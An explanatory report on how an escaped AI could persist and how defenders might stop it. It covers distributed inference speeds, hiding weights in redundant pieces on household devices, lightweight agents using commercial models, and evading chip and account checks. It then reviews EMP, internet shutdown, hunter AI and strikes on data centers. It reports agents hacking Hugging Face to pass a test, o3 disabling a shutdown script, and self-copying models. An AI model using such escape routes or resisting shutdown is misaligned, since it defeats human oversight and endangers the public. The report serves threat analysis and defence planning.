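Full copies of the AI lose the least by being far apart because they can cooperate in ordinary text. A message of a few kilobytes crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, and the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident coordinated through notes in a shared package store. A thousand copies in a thousand buildings could work together almost as well as a thousand in one data center. But each copy is only as capable as the model its own building can run, and to use a larger model, the AI has to split it across several buildings.

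### Why a split model is slow

A language model passes each token through a long series of steps called layers. To split the model over the internet, engineers give each machine a block of consecutive layers. The first machine runs its block and sends the resulting numbers to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains that this is slow because each token depends on the one before it, so the machines can't start the next token until they have finished the current one.

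Take a top open model compressed to 250 gigabytes. The best gaming cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, so eight would hold the weights and ten would leave some room to work. If the ten cards are in ten homes, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from each one to the next, every token takes at least

10 × 0.05 seconds = 0.5 seconds.

At two tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes over eight minutes. A long task can require an agent to produce a million tokens, which would take nearly six days. In a data center, messages between chips take millionths of a second, so they add almost no delay.

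The AI can raise its total output by working on many requests at once, since the machines would otherwise sit idle while a token travels between them. According to *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for decentralized AI, a chip generating text spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. It can use each reading for several requests, so extra requests add little time at first. With 32 requests, the ten machines could produce up to 64 tokens a second, but each request would still advance at only two tokens a second.

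Memory limits how many requests can run at once, because the chips must store intermediate results for each one. In Prime Intellect's example, an 80-gigabyte chip running an older model with 13 billion parameters has room for 15 requests of about 4,000 tokens each.

A split model therefore suits work that divides into independent pieces, such as writing thousands of fraudulent emails or checking many servers for the same flaw. It is much worse at a single long chain of reasoning, or at fighting defenders who respond within minutes.

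### Speeds measured over the internet

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) describes an early test of this approach using Petals, a system that lets volunteers pool their chips. A model with 176 billion parameters, running on 14 servers in Europe and North America, produced 0.83 tokens a second.

The developers also ran a laboratory test that closely resembles the calculation above. Ten gaming cards served ten users over a simulated network with a 100-millisecond round trip, and each user got 0.34 tokens a second. Cutting the round trip to under 5 milliseconds raised the speed to 1.05 tokens a second. The longer delay had therefore added about two seconds to every token, so the half-second estimate is optimistic. Bandwidth mattered much less. With the shorter round trip, ten times the bandwidth raised the speed only from 1.05 to 1.17 tokens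 a second.

Newer software is better at keeping the machines busy. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, present BloomBee, a system that compresses data and sends it while the machines are computing. They ran a model with 30 billion parameters on three chips in California, New Jersey and Canada, handling 32 requests at a time.

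| System | Parameters | Machines | Tokens per second, each request | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals | 176 billion | 10 gaming cards, simulated 100-millisecond round trip | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| BloomBee | 30 billion | 3 chips in the US and Canada | 3.4 | 108 |
| BloomBee | 30 billion | 3 chips, simulated slow home connection | 2.1 | 67 |

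In a comparable test on three chips in a single fast cluster, BloomBee's best total was 117 tokens a second. So with enough parallel requests, distance reduced total output very little. All these models are old, though, and each request still ran slowly.

Speculative decoding can speed up a single request. A small model on one machine guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one trip through the machines. If it accepts five, the AI gets five tokens for one trip's delay. Starlog's *Shard*, a web summary of a research project's code, reports that this and related methods sped up a 671-billion-parameter model from 1.87 to 30 tokens a second. This figure has much less evidence behind it than the others, but if it is right, a large split model can run fast enough for most purposes.

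The drawback is that the machines must send data for every guess, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues calculate the connection speed above which guessing saves time. Leaving out computing time, their formula comes to

S = B × (N − a) × D ÷ ((a − 1) × t),

where B is the number of requests, N the guesses per request, a the tokens accepted per trip, D the data per token and t the delay between machines. In their tests D was about 13 kilobytes. With 16 guesses, five accepted tokens and a 50-millisecond delay, one request needs a connection of about 6 megabits per second, but 32 requests need about 183. In BloomBee's tests with 32 requests, guessing raised output by 12.5 percent in the fast cluster but cut it from 95 to 75 tokens a second at 250 megabits. Over home connections, an AI could have one fairly quick line of thought or many slow ones, but probably not many quick ones.

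A model runs most efficiently when it is scattered least. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) split a 32-billion-parameter model among seven gaming cards in separate data centers. They found that each additional machine in the chain added more delay than its computing power saved. Their software therefore uses as few machines per copy as it can and keeps each copy within one region. An AI that did the same would run faster, but defenders would have fewer places to search for it.

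Scattered machines also fail often. Shard stops if one machine drops out, and it can't use computers behind ordinary home routers. Petals ran with four of its 14 servers behind firewalls, and when a server failed, it switched to another that held the same layers. Defenders could stop a model without spares by removing one machine, but to stop a design like Petals, they would have to remove every machine that held a particular layer.

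### Training over the internet

To improve on the model it started with, a scattered AI would have to train that model further or train a new one. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at about 60 megabits per second. It calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over such connections would take 5,000 years using the simplest way of sharing the work.

Newer methods, in which the machines exchange far less data, have made training over the internet practical on a smaller scale. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters that was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, though those models were older and differences in training data make the comparison rough.

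These projects are still tiny compared with a frontier developer's. The 40-day run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis could do that many operations in under a minute at 40 percent of their top speed.

Both projects let anyone contribute without approval, so the methods already work with strangers' machines. A rogue AI would still have to control hundreds of machines for weeks to get a mediocre model. It could more easily download a better model whenever a developer published one, though that model might not share the rogue AI's aims.

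### How good a model fits on one chip

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its index of general ability. In October it found a gap of six to seven months in hacking (*Open-weight models*). The gap may be wider on tests that developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. But in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

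The largest open models need a cluster, but smaller ones fit on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

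Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in practice may be longer than tests suggest. The trouble small models had in Anthropic's replication tests supports this. A server chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold models more than twice as large as a gaming card can, so the models it runs should lag less. In Palisade Research's experiment, the model that copied itself from machine to machine needed only one AI chip.

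An AI hidden on single cards is therefore weak compared with the newest models, but it will become more capable as small models improve. If the lag is a year, agents as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 will fit on a gaming card by the summer of 2027. By then defenders will have better models for finding and repairing flaws, which will help a company that uses them. A hospital that hasn't updated its software will be just as exposed to the older attack.

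Even well-run organizations need time to install security fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Efficiency gains also reduce the hardware an AI needs for a given level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, work that takes twenty chips today would take two to four in a year and less than one in two years. The number will probably fall more slowly, because part of the price drop comes from competition and better chips.

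Training a model to a given capability also takes less computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold annually, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If this continues, Barnett expects controls on computing power to become unworkable at some point. This could happen, for instance, if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

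### Agents without weights of their own

An agent can be both small and powerful if someone else runs the model. OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent, stores each agent's instructions and memories in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. An agent can copy these files to a new server in less than a second, then install OpenClaw and continue working there. The server needs no AI chip, because the agent sends its prompts to a commercial model and gets that model's full speed and ability.

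In return, the agent depends completely on the company that runs the model. The company can read every prompt, train the model to refuse harmful requests and close the account. The company's main difficulty is recognizing the agent, since a legitimate business agent also runs all night, rents servers and sends itself notes. An agent that loses one account could open another, use a stolen key or switch to a different company. Switching companies would change the model that interprets the agent's instructions, so the agent might behave differently.

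Because only a few companies offer the strongest models, they have a good chance of stopping such agents if they share what they find. That chance shrinks as open models improve, because many companies can host an open model and an agent could eventually run one itself. This arrangement is a poor substitute for escape for a developer's model whose goal is to preserve its own weights, because it preserves only the goals and plans that the model has written down.

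### Copies that wait

An inactive copy on a portable drive uses no power and sends no traffic, so defenders could find it only by searching the right drive. Thousands of people legitimately keep copies of open models' weights, so an AI built on an open model only has to hide its own notes and arrange for someone or something to restart it.

An AI could also follow the plan Gruetzemacher describes and leave its weights in pieces on household devices, with a program to restart it later. It would then return knowing how its first attempt had failed. He thinks collecting enough login details would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills.

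The AI could store its model reliably on unreliable devices by keeping several copies of each piece. A 1-terabyte model would fill 125 devices that hold 8 gigabytes each. If each device had a 70 percent chance of surviving the emergency with its data intact, a single copy of the model would almost certainly lose at least one piece. With ten copies of every piece, on 1,250 devices, the chance of recovering the whole model would exceed 99.9 percent. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a manufacturer's update could wipe thousands of devices at once, so the AI would have to use many different kinds of device.

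Running the model on those devices would be much harder. If data took 50 milliseconds to pass from each of 125 devices to the next, a token would take more than six seconds and a 1,000-token answer an hour and three quarters, even if the devices computed instantly. The AI would do better to collect the pieces on a proper cluster, but renting or stealing one would give defenders another chance to notice it. The restart program is also a weak point, because it has to keep running and its stolen passwords have to keep working. Defenders could disrupt it by making people reset their devices and change their passwords before restoring normal service.

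### What chip tracking and customer checks could find

Barnett thinks governments could track new chips from the few factories that make them much more easily than they could find chips already sold. Tracking could still miss smuggled chips, and governments may refuse to disclose the chips in military data centers.

Barnett also discusses capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests distributed training, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic. A model split across machines would be harder to detect if it were only running, not training. At two tokens a second, a 30-billion-parameter model working on one request would send about 0.2 megabits per second between machines, much less than a video call. The regular timing of this traffic might still reveal the model.

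Cloud companies could check who is renting their chips and how they pay. A single order for twenty chips is unremarkable, and a human helper with a real business would probably pass the check. Running a thousand copies of the AI would take very large orders or many accounts. If each account had only a 10 percent chance of failing a check, an AI with twenty accounts would have an 88 percent chance of losing at least one. Finding one account might not lead defenders to the others, but it would give them a reason to start looking.

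An agent that uses a commercial model has no chips to track, so the checks that matter are the model provider's. Neither chip tracking nor the provider's checks would find an inactive copy on a drive or a small model on a gaming card that someone bought years ago. Barnett warns that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. If such a model could run on a gaming card, they would have to monitor people's home computers as well.

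## Could defenders destroy the hardware or cut the network?

Defenders may be unable to switch the AI off one host at a time if it has spread to machines they can't find or to countries that won't help. They could then try to disable all the computers or connections over a wide area, including those the AI isn't using. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three ways to do this: setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing AI tools to fight the rogue AI.

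He chose these three because the United States might be able to use them alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He sets aside local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks both probably belong in an overall plan. He also assumes an extreme case, where the AI is spreading around the world, can function without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. His conclusions therefore have little bearing on an AI that occupies a few known buildings, where he thinks less destructive measures would probably work better.

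### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse has three parts. E1 is very fast and intense, E2 resembles lightning, and E3 is slower and drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it is the greatest danger to electronics.

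Any piece of metal in the path of the pulse acts as an antenna. The usual benchmark for E1's peak strength is 50,000 volts per meter, and beyond a certain size a bigger bomb hardly raises it. One centimeter of metal would pick up about

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts,

which can permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment attached to long cables is at greatest risk.

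Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, so the same centimeter of metal would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry block less, but still a significant amount. Vermeer suspects that large data centers, the most likely targets, are built in a way that shields them especially well. Many devices also have built-in protection against static electricity. The damage depends too on which way the wires point and whether the device is switched on, and he concludes that nobody could know the result without setting off a real pulse. Power lines are more exposed because they are long and outdoors, so a pulse might black out a region and leave the AI's chips running on backup generators.

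The strong part of the pulse also covers less ground than people might expect. To reach peak strength at ground level, the weapon must generally explode at a height of less than 100 kilometers. The pulse then reaches more than a million square kilometers, but it exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, an area the size of South Korea. By Vermeer's estimate, covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. As an illustration for the whole world, he supposes that the defenders need to cover a tenth of its land:

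150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Defenders would have to space the explosions out, because each one ionizes the air, and the air must recover before the next can work properly. Nobody knows how long that takes. An AI that survived the first explosions might use the gaps to move or prepare.

Vermeer thinks a pulse would be viable only if four conditions held. It would have to damage enough of the electronics the AI relies on. The United States would need enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them. The attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to keep fighting. And it would have to avoid provoking other nuclear powers into retaliating, although a salvo of American warheads would look like the start of a nuclear war. Warning other governments might reduce that danger, but it would take time and could alert the AI.

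He considers it extremely unlikely that all four requirements could be met, especially for a worldwide pulse. It would be particularly hard to hurt the AI more than people because they share infrastructure. People would lose the computers, telephones and power they needed to find the surviving copies. An AI with shielded robots, or a backup on a drive in a metal cabinet, might recover before people did. Defenders would need far fewer explosions if they aimed only at known data centers, but they could usually cut the power to those instead.

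### Three ways to shut down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop copies of the AI from spreading and working together. It would leave the machines intact. Vermeer examines attacks on the internet's routing, naming system and physical connections, and thinks defenders could conceivably use all three at once.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol, and routers use these announcements to choose paths for data. The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

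The US government would have to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers at the same time, and most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the routing change and might reverse it automatically. Whoever controlled the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check routing announcements could make those networks reject genuine routes, but few networks use them. A capable AI might also build its own routes through smaller networks it controlled.

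With only the American providers, the government might still be able to isolate the United States from the rest of the world. That could help if the AI was still on only one side of the border. If copies already existed on both sides, each group could keep running separately.

Attacking the domain name system would be politically easier. This system translates a name, such as a company's web address, into the numerical address that computers use. Twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The defenders would still have to disable or alter nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world.

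Even then, names would keep working for a while because many other computers store recent answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. In that time, an AI with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out a large model's weights ten times. It could also save the numerical addresses it needed and avoid using names. Vermeer calls the naming system "a solution to a human problem", and losing it might inconvenience the defenders more than the AI.

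Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Networks exchange much of their traffic at internet exchange points, buildings where many companies' equipment connects. There are more than 1,000 of these, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned, but traffic is heavily concentrated. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of it. One estimate for 2016 was that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centers in a single Virginia county.

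Many links would remain. Large technology companies have private cables, countries have internal networks, and satellites bypass cables. Disconnecting the network completely would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government. Vermeer considers this physically impossible on any useful timescale.

A partial network shutdown that left only slow connections would slow the AI's spread, because a large model's weights would take days to copy and a single interruption could spoil the transfer. The shutdown could also stop models split across machines and agents that depend on a commercial model. Full copies would keep running and could still exchange short messages, and inactive copies would be unaffected.

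None of the three methods removes a copy of the AI, so Vermeer classes them all as containment. The defenders would still have to find and delete the AI without the internet before restoring the network. They could not easily share evidence, log in to distant machines or send out security updates. A shutdown is therefore most useful when defenders already have people near the infected machines who know what to look for.

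### AI tools that fight the rogue AI

AI tools could reach copies of the rogue AI that people can't find by hand. Vermeer describes two kinds of tools, one to deprive the rogue AI of computing power and one to delete it.

The first idea, from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and fill the processors with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI little to run on. Cryptocurrency-mining malware already takes over processors similarly, but for profit. To succeed, the vermin would have to break into computers, adapt to new kinds of machine and compete with an AI that was trying to remove them. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove them afterward, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

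The second kind, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would enter infected systems and delete the rogue AI. It would have to be good at hacking, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. The hunter might lose if it had to wait for permission and the rogue AI didn't, but giving it enough freedom to win could create a second rogue AI.

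The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power. The defenders could give it whole data centers, while an escaped AI would have to use whatever machines it could rent or break into. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter if more computing power makes an AI more capable in practice. The advantage would shrink if the escaped AI was also hidden inside a large data center.

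Researchers have built some of the parts, such as Guan and colleagues' worm and Palisade Research's self-copying agents, but neither had to take a machine from another AI. A rogue AI could repair the flaw it used to break into a server, and the hunter would then have to find a different way in. Both kinds of tool would also break into computers without their owners' consent, and vermin that took over a hospital's computers could do as much harm as the rogue AI.

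People could lose control of a hunter even if it had no hostile aims, just as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. A hunter told to remove every copy could never confirm that it had finished, so it could keep breaking into machines long after the danger had passed. An expiry date would help, provided the hunter couldn't change it.

Gruetzemacher takes a more relaxed view and puts "countermeasure AI" in his mildest class of response, alongside closer monitoring. This makes sense for a tool that searches a company's network with the company's permission, since the company can switch it off. Releasing a program that spreads uninvited across the world would be a much more drastic response. The defenders could also offer a search tool to hosts everywhere, much as antivirus companies distribute updates, but this would miss machines whose owners refused it or never heard of it.

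Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but stresses that they are highly speculative. He also suggests combining the options by using the tools first, then a shutdown to limit the AI's spread, and a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a tool that hunts copies of the AI needs the network to reach them, so cutting connections first would protect the copies on the other side.

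### Bombing data centers and power plants

After a cursory look, Vermeer left out attacks on computing and power infrastructure because he thought they would be difficult to scale up to the whole world, though he lists them as a subject for future study. His objection is strong if the AI runs on thousands of scattered machines, but much weaker if it needs a few very large sites.

Large data centers are easy to hit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes this to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. Data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, and those used for frontier AI can be much larger. Most are above ground and hard to conceal. They are also expensive and slow to rebuild.

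The defenders would rarely need a missile to shut down a site in their own country, because the host can send someone to disconnect the servers. A strike would make sense if the AI's operators were protecting it, if the AI had kept people out of the building, or if a foreign government refused to act. The defenders would then need to know they had the right building, and working data centers look much alike from outside.

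Defenders could attack the site's power supply instead. This would do less damage to the computers, so the owner could use them again later. But the grid might bring in electricity from elsewhere, the site could switch to its generators, and the model weights would remain on the drives. Attacking the building can also destroy the drives, but only in the parts the attack reaches.

Even if the defenders destroyed every large site that Epoch AI tracks, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity would probably remain. The AI would find it much harder to train a successor or do the work of a large organization, but the remaining hardware could run a great many copies of it. Most of the world's AI hardware is in the United States, so a worldwide campaign would also begin with Americans destroying their own AI industry.

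### What happened in the attacks of 2026

Armies attacked data centers several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how much a strike can do. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the earliest of these attacks, in March, was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a conflict.

On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes also set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack took two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirates region offline. An availability zone is a data center or group of data centers that can take over when another zone in the region fails. Christian (2026), in *War in the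 Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this backup system failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software suffered outages.

Six months later, Amazon still could not restore data held only in one of the Emirates zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A rogue AI with a copy of itself elsewhere could also resume work.

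The strikes also showed how hard it is to know what a data center is running. The US military used Amazon's cloud for some of its work, and Iranian media described the Bahrain strike as an attempt to identify the site's role in supporting enemy forces. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work for the United States or Israel. Defenders searching for a rogue AI from abroad could face the same uncertainty.

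Data centers also became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In September, Russian attacks disrupted internet access for 100,000 Ukrainian households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Ukraine then struck data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and the Vladimir region on 11 October. These attacks shut down two of Yandex's six major data centers and knocked out parts of another.

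Yandex had practiced for the loss of a data center by shutting one down and moving its work to the other five. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that the company's cloud went into emergency mode after the third strike, which an analyst took to mean that it had no spare capacity. People across Russia lost access to taxis, payments and email, and companies that rented Yandex's machines went offline too. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) adds that the outages affected glucose monitoring for people with diabetes and that people in several neighboring countries couldn't order taxis.

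Yandex then recovered faster than Amazon had. It had restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Experts estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. Yandex also relocated the three supercomputers it used to train AI models, which suggests that at least some of their hardware had survived.

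By 10 November, Yandex had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates that the lost 2.84 percent could amount to roughly 100,000 terabytes, about 100,000 times the size of a top open model's weights. But according to Yandex, customers who used its cloud backup tools lost no data.

These attacks are good evidence that a few strikes can take away a lot of computing power for months. They are weaker evidence about destroying a rogue AI, because neither attacker was trying to erase every copy of a particular program. Still, the pattern in the data losses is discouraging for defenders, because an ordinary company could survive a strike by keeping a copy of its data elsewhere, and an AI that expected an attack would have good reason to copy itself in the same way.

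### Sabotage between states

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centers could prevent a dangerous AI from being built at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would let a rival race toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Such an AI could let the rival dominate every other country if the rival kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if the rival lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

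Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious actions a state could take. It would begin by spying on the project, then secretly interfere with it, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. If that wasn't enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Physical attacks come next, though they think such attacks would probably be unnecessary. Beyond that, states could attack many data centers at once or threaten other assets.

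Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project from all this. Data centers above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival could attack during construction. To keep conflicts from spreading, they recommend placing large data centers far from cities, agreeing on what each step of the ladder means, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

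The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weak points. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual and mostly out of sight, so a rival could easily strike too early or too late. Secret sabotage is also a poor threat because a developer that blames a failed training run on a software fault won't realize that anyone is prepared to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, but they also value attacks that leave few signs. Sabotage may only delay a project that has saved its weights and still has its researchers. The threat will weaken further if efficiency gains let developers train powerful models at smaller, harder-to-find sites.

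Sabotage is less effective against a rogue AI than against a rival state. A state has territory, a known government and a great deal to lose, so a threat can change its plans. An AI may have little to lose if it expects people to switch it off anyway. Gruetzemacher thinks strong defenses could still deter a hostile AI by making it harder to plan a takeover with confidence. This would work only if the AI judged its chances realistically and preferred waiting or cooperating to taking the risk.

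The methods also work better against an unfinished model than a finished one. Corrupting a training run can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but once the AI has a working copy elsewhere, damaging the original data center doesn't affect that copy. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that people might be unable to regain control after a single powerful system escaped.

A rogue AI's machines may also be in a country that never wanted it there. That country's government would be one of the defenders, with legal authority to enter the building and access to the people who run it. A foreign missile strike on the servers could end that government's help, and if it didn't believe the explanation for the strike, the other defenders would also have to fight a war with that country.

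## Would people be willing to switch it off?

A company or government that could stop a rogue AI might still choose not to, because people depend on the same hardware as the AI. The chips, power and networks that keep it running also support payments, medical records and the AI services that many people now use for work. Whoever orders a shutdown would be certain to disrupt these services, and might later learn that the AI was not a threat.

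### What makes a system hard to unplug

When Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, visited the British Foreign Office to discuss the risks of AI, officials there asked whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Can’t we just unplug it?*, Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off, any one of which may be enough. Recent events provide an example of each:

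| Property | How it gets in the way | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice the system's power or its harmful aims | OpenAI discovered the attack ten weeks after its agents began leaving each other notes |
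| Robustness | No single failure stops the system | Virginia data centers kept computing on backup power when the grid faltered |
| Dependence | People would lose something they value | Strikes on Yandex's data centers interrupted payments and glucose monitoring |
| Defense | The system, or someone acting for it, resists | OpenAI's o3 disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs |
| Expansionism | The system spreads faster than people can remove it | A small model copied itself to three more machines in under three hours |

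Dependence can keep people from using a switch that works, even when they know about the danger. Sourbut argues that the damage a shutdown would do to other things makes it less attractive overall, and also gives the people who care about those things a reason to oppose it. A hospital that uses an AI to read scans and a company that sells access to it may both accept that the AI is risky and still want someone else to go first. Sourbut compares this to climate policy, where countries struggle to agree on who should give up what, even though the danger is fairly clear.

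Sourbut expects dependence to cause trouble before most of the other properties, and thinks emotional attachment might matter as much as money. There is already some evidence of this. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Sourbut also expects some people to oppose shutdowns out of concern for the AI's welfare. Sourbut thinks this concern is probably misplaced for present systems but acknowledges that nobody knows.

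This dependence can develop without anyone intending it. Developers compete for customers by making their systems fast, reliable and useful, which also makes the systems harder to give up. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which, over years, people hand critical work to AI systems and lose the skills to do it themselves. Eventually they might be unable to agree on a shutdown, even though no AI had ever resisted one.

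### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off a popular AI model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It objected to what it called the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

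The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only a narrow method, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* dates the end of the order to 30 June, 18 days after it began.

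This shows that a government will sometimes switch off a widely used AI on disputed evidence. But it was an unusually easy case. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. The models that were switched off didn't resist, and the company obeyed. To stop a rogue AI, the defenders might have to shut down whole data centers, including the ones that run the alternatives.

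Bove, citing Politico, reports that before the order, Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would have a lot to lose by acting on an uncertain alarm. But Anthropic believed the model was safe, so the episode doesn't show what it would do if its own staff thought a model had gone rogue.

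The attacks on data centers in 2026 are a better guide to the effects of losing a whole site. Yandex needed three weeks to restore its main services. A planned shutdown could be less disruptive, because the host could first move hospitals' and banks' work elsewhere. That takes time, though, and if the AI has hidden itself in a customer's files, the host might move the AI too.

An AI Policy Institute poll, cited in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), found that 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. But respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and people might feel differently if using the switch meant losing their bank's website for three weeks.

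### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule can help defenders decide. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the loss it would prevent and C the cost of the shutdown. Acting is worthwhile when

p × s × L > C.

Suppose the AI would cause $10 trillion in damage, about a third of annual US GDP, and a shutdown has an even chance of preventing it. Then s × L is $5 trillion. A $10 billion shutdown is justified if p is above 0.2 percent, but a $1 trillion shutdown only if p is above 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that defenders need much less evidence to justify a small shutdown than a large one.

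Delay makes the decision harder in two ways. As the AI spreads, the defenders have to switch off more, which raises C, and they are more likely to miss a copy, which lowers s. With L still at $10 trillion, the required probability might change like this:

| What the defenders must shut down | Chance of success (s) | Cost (C) | Required probability (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center, on the first day | 0.8 | $10 billion | 0.125% |
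| Several cloud regions, after a week | 0.5 | $100 billion | 2% |
| National networks and power, after a month | 0.3 | $1 trillion | 33% |
| The same, once copies are abroad | 0.1 | $1 trillion | 100% |

In the last row, a shutdown would not be worth its cost even if the defenders were certain about the threat.

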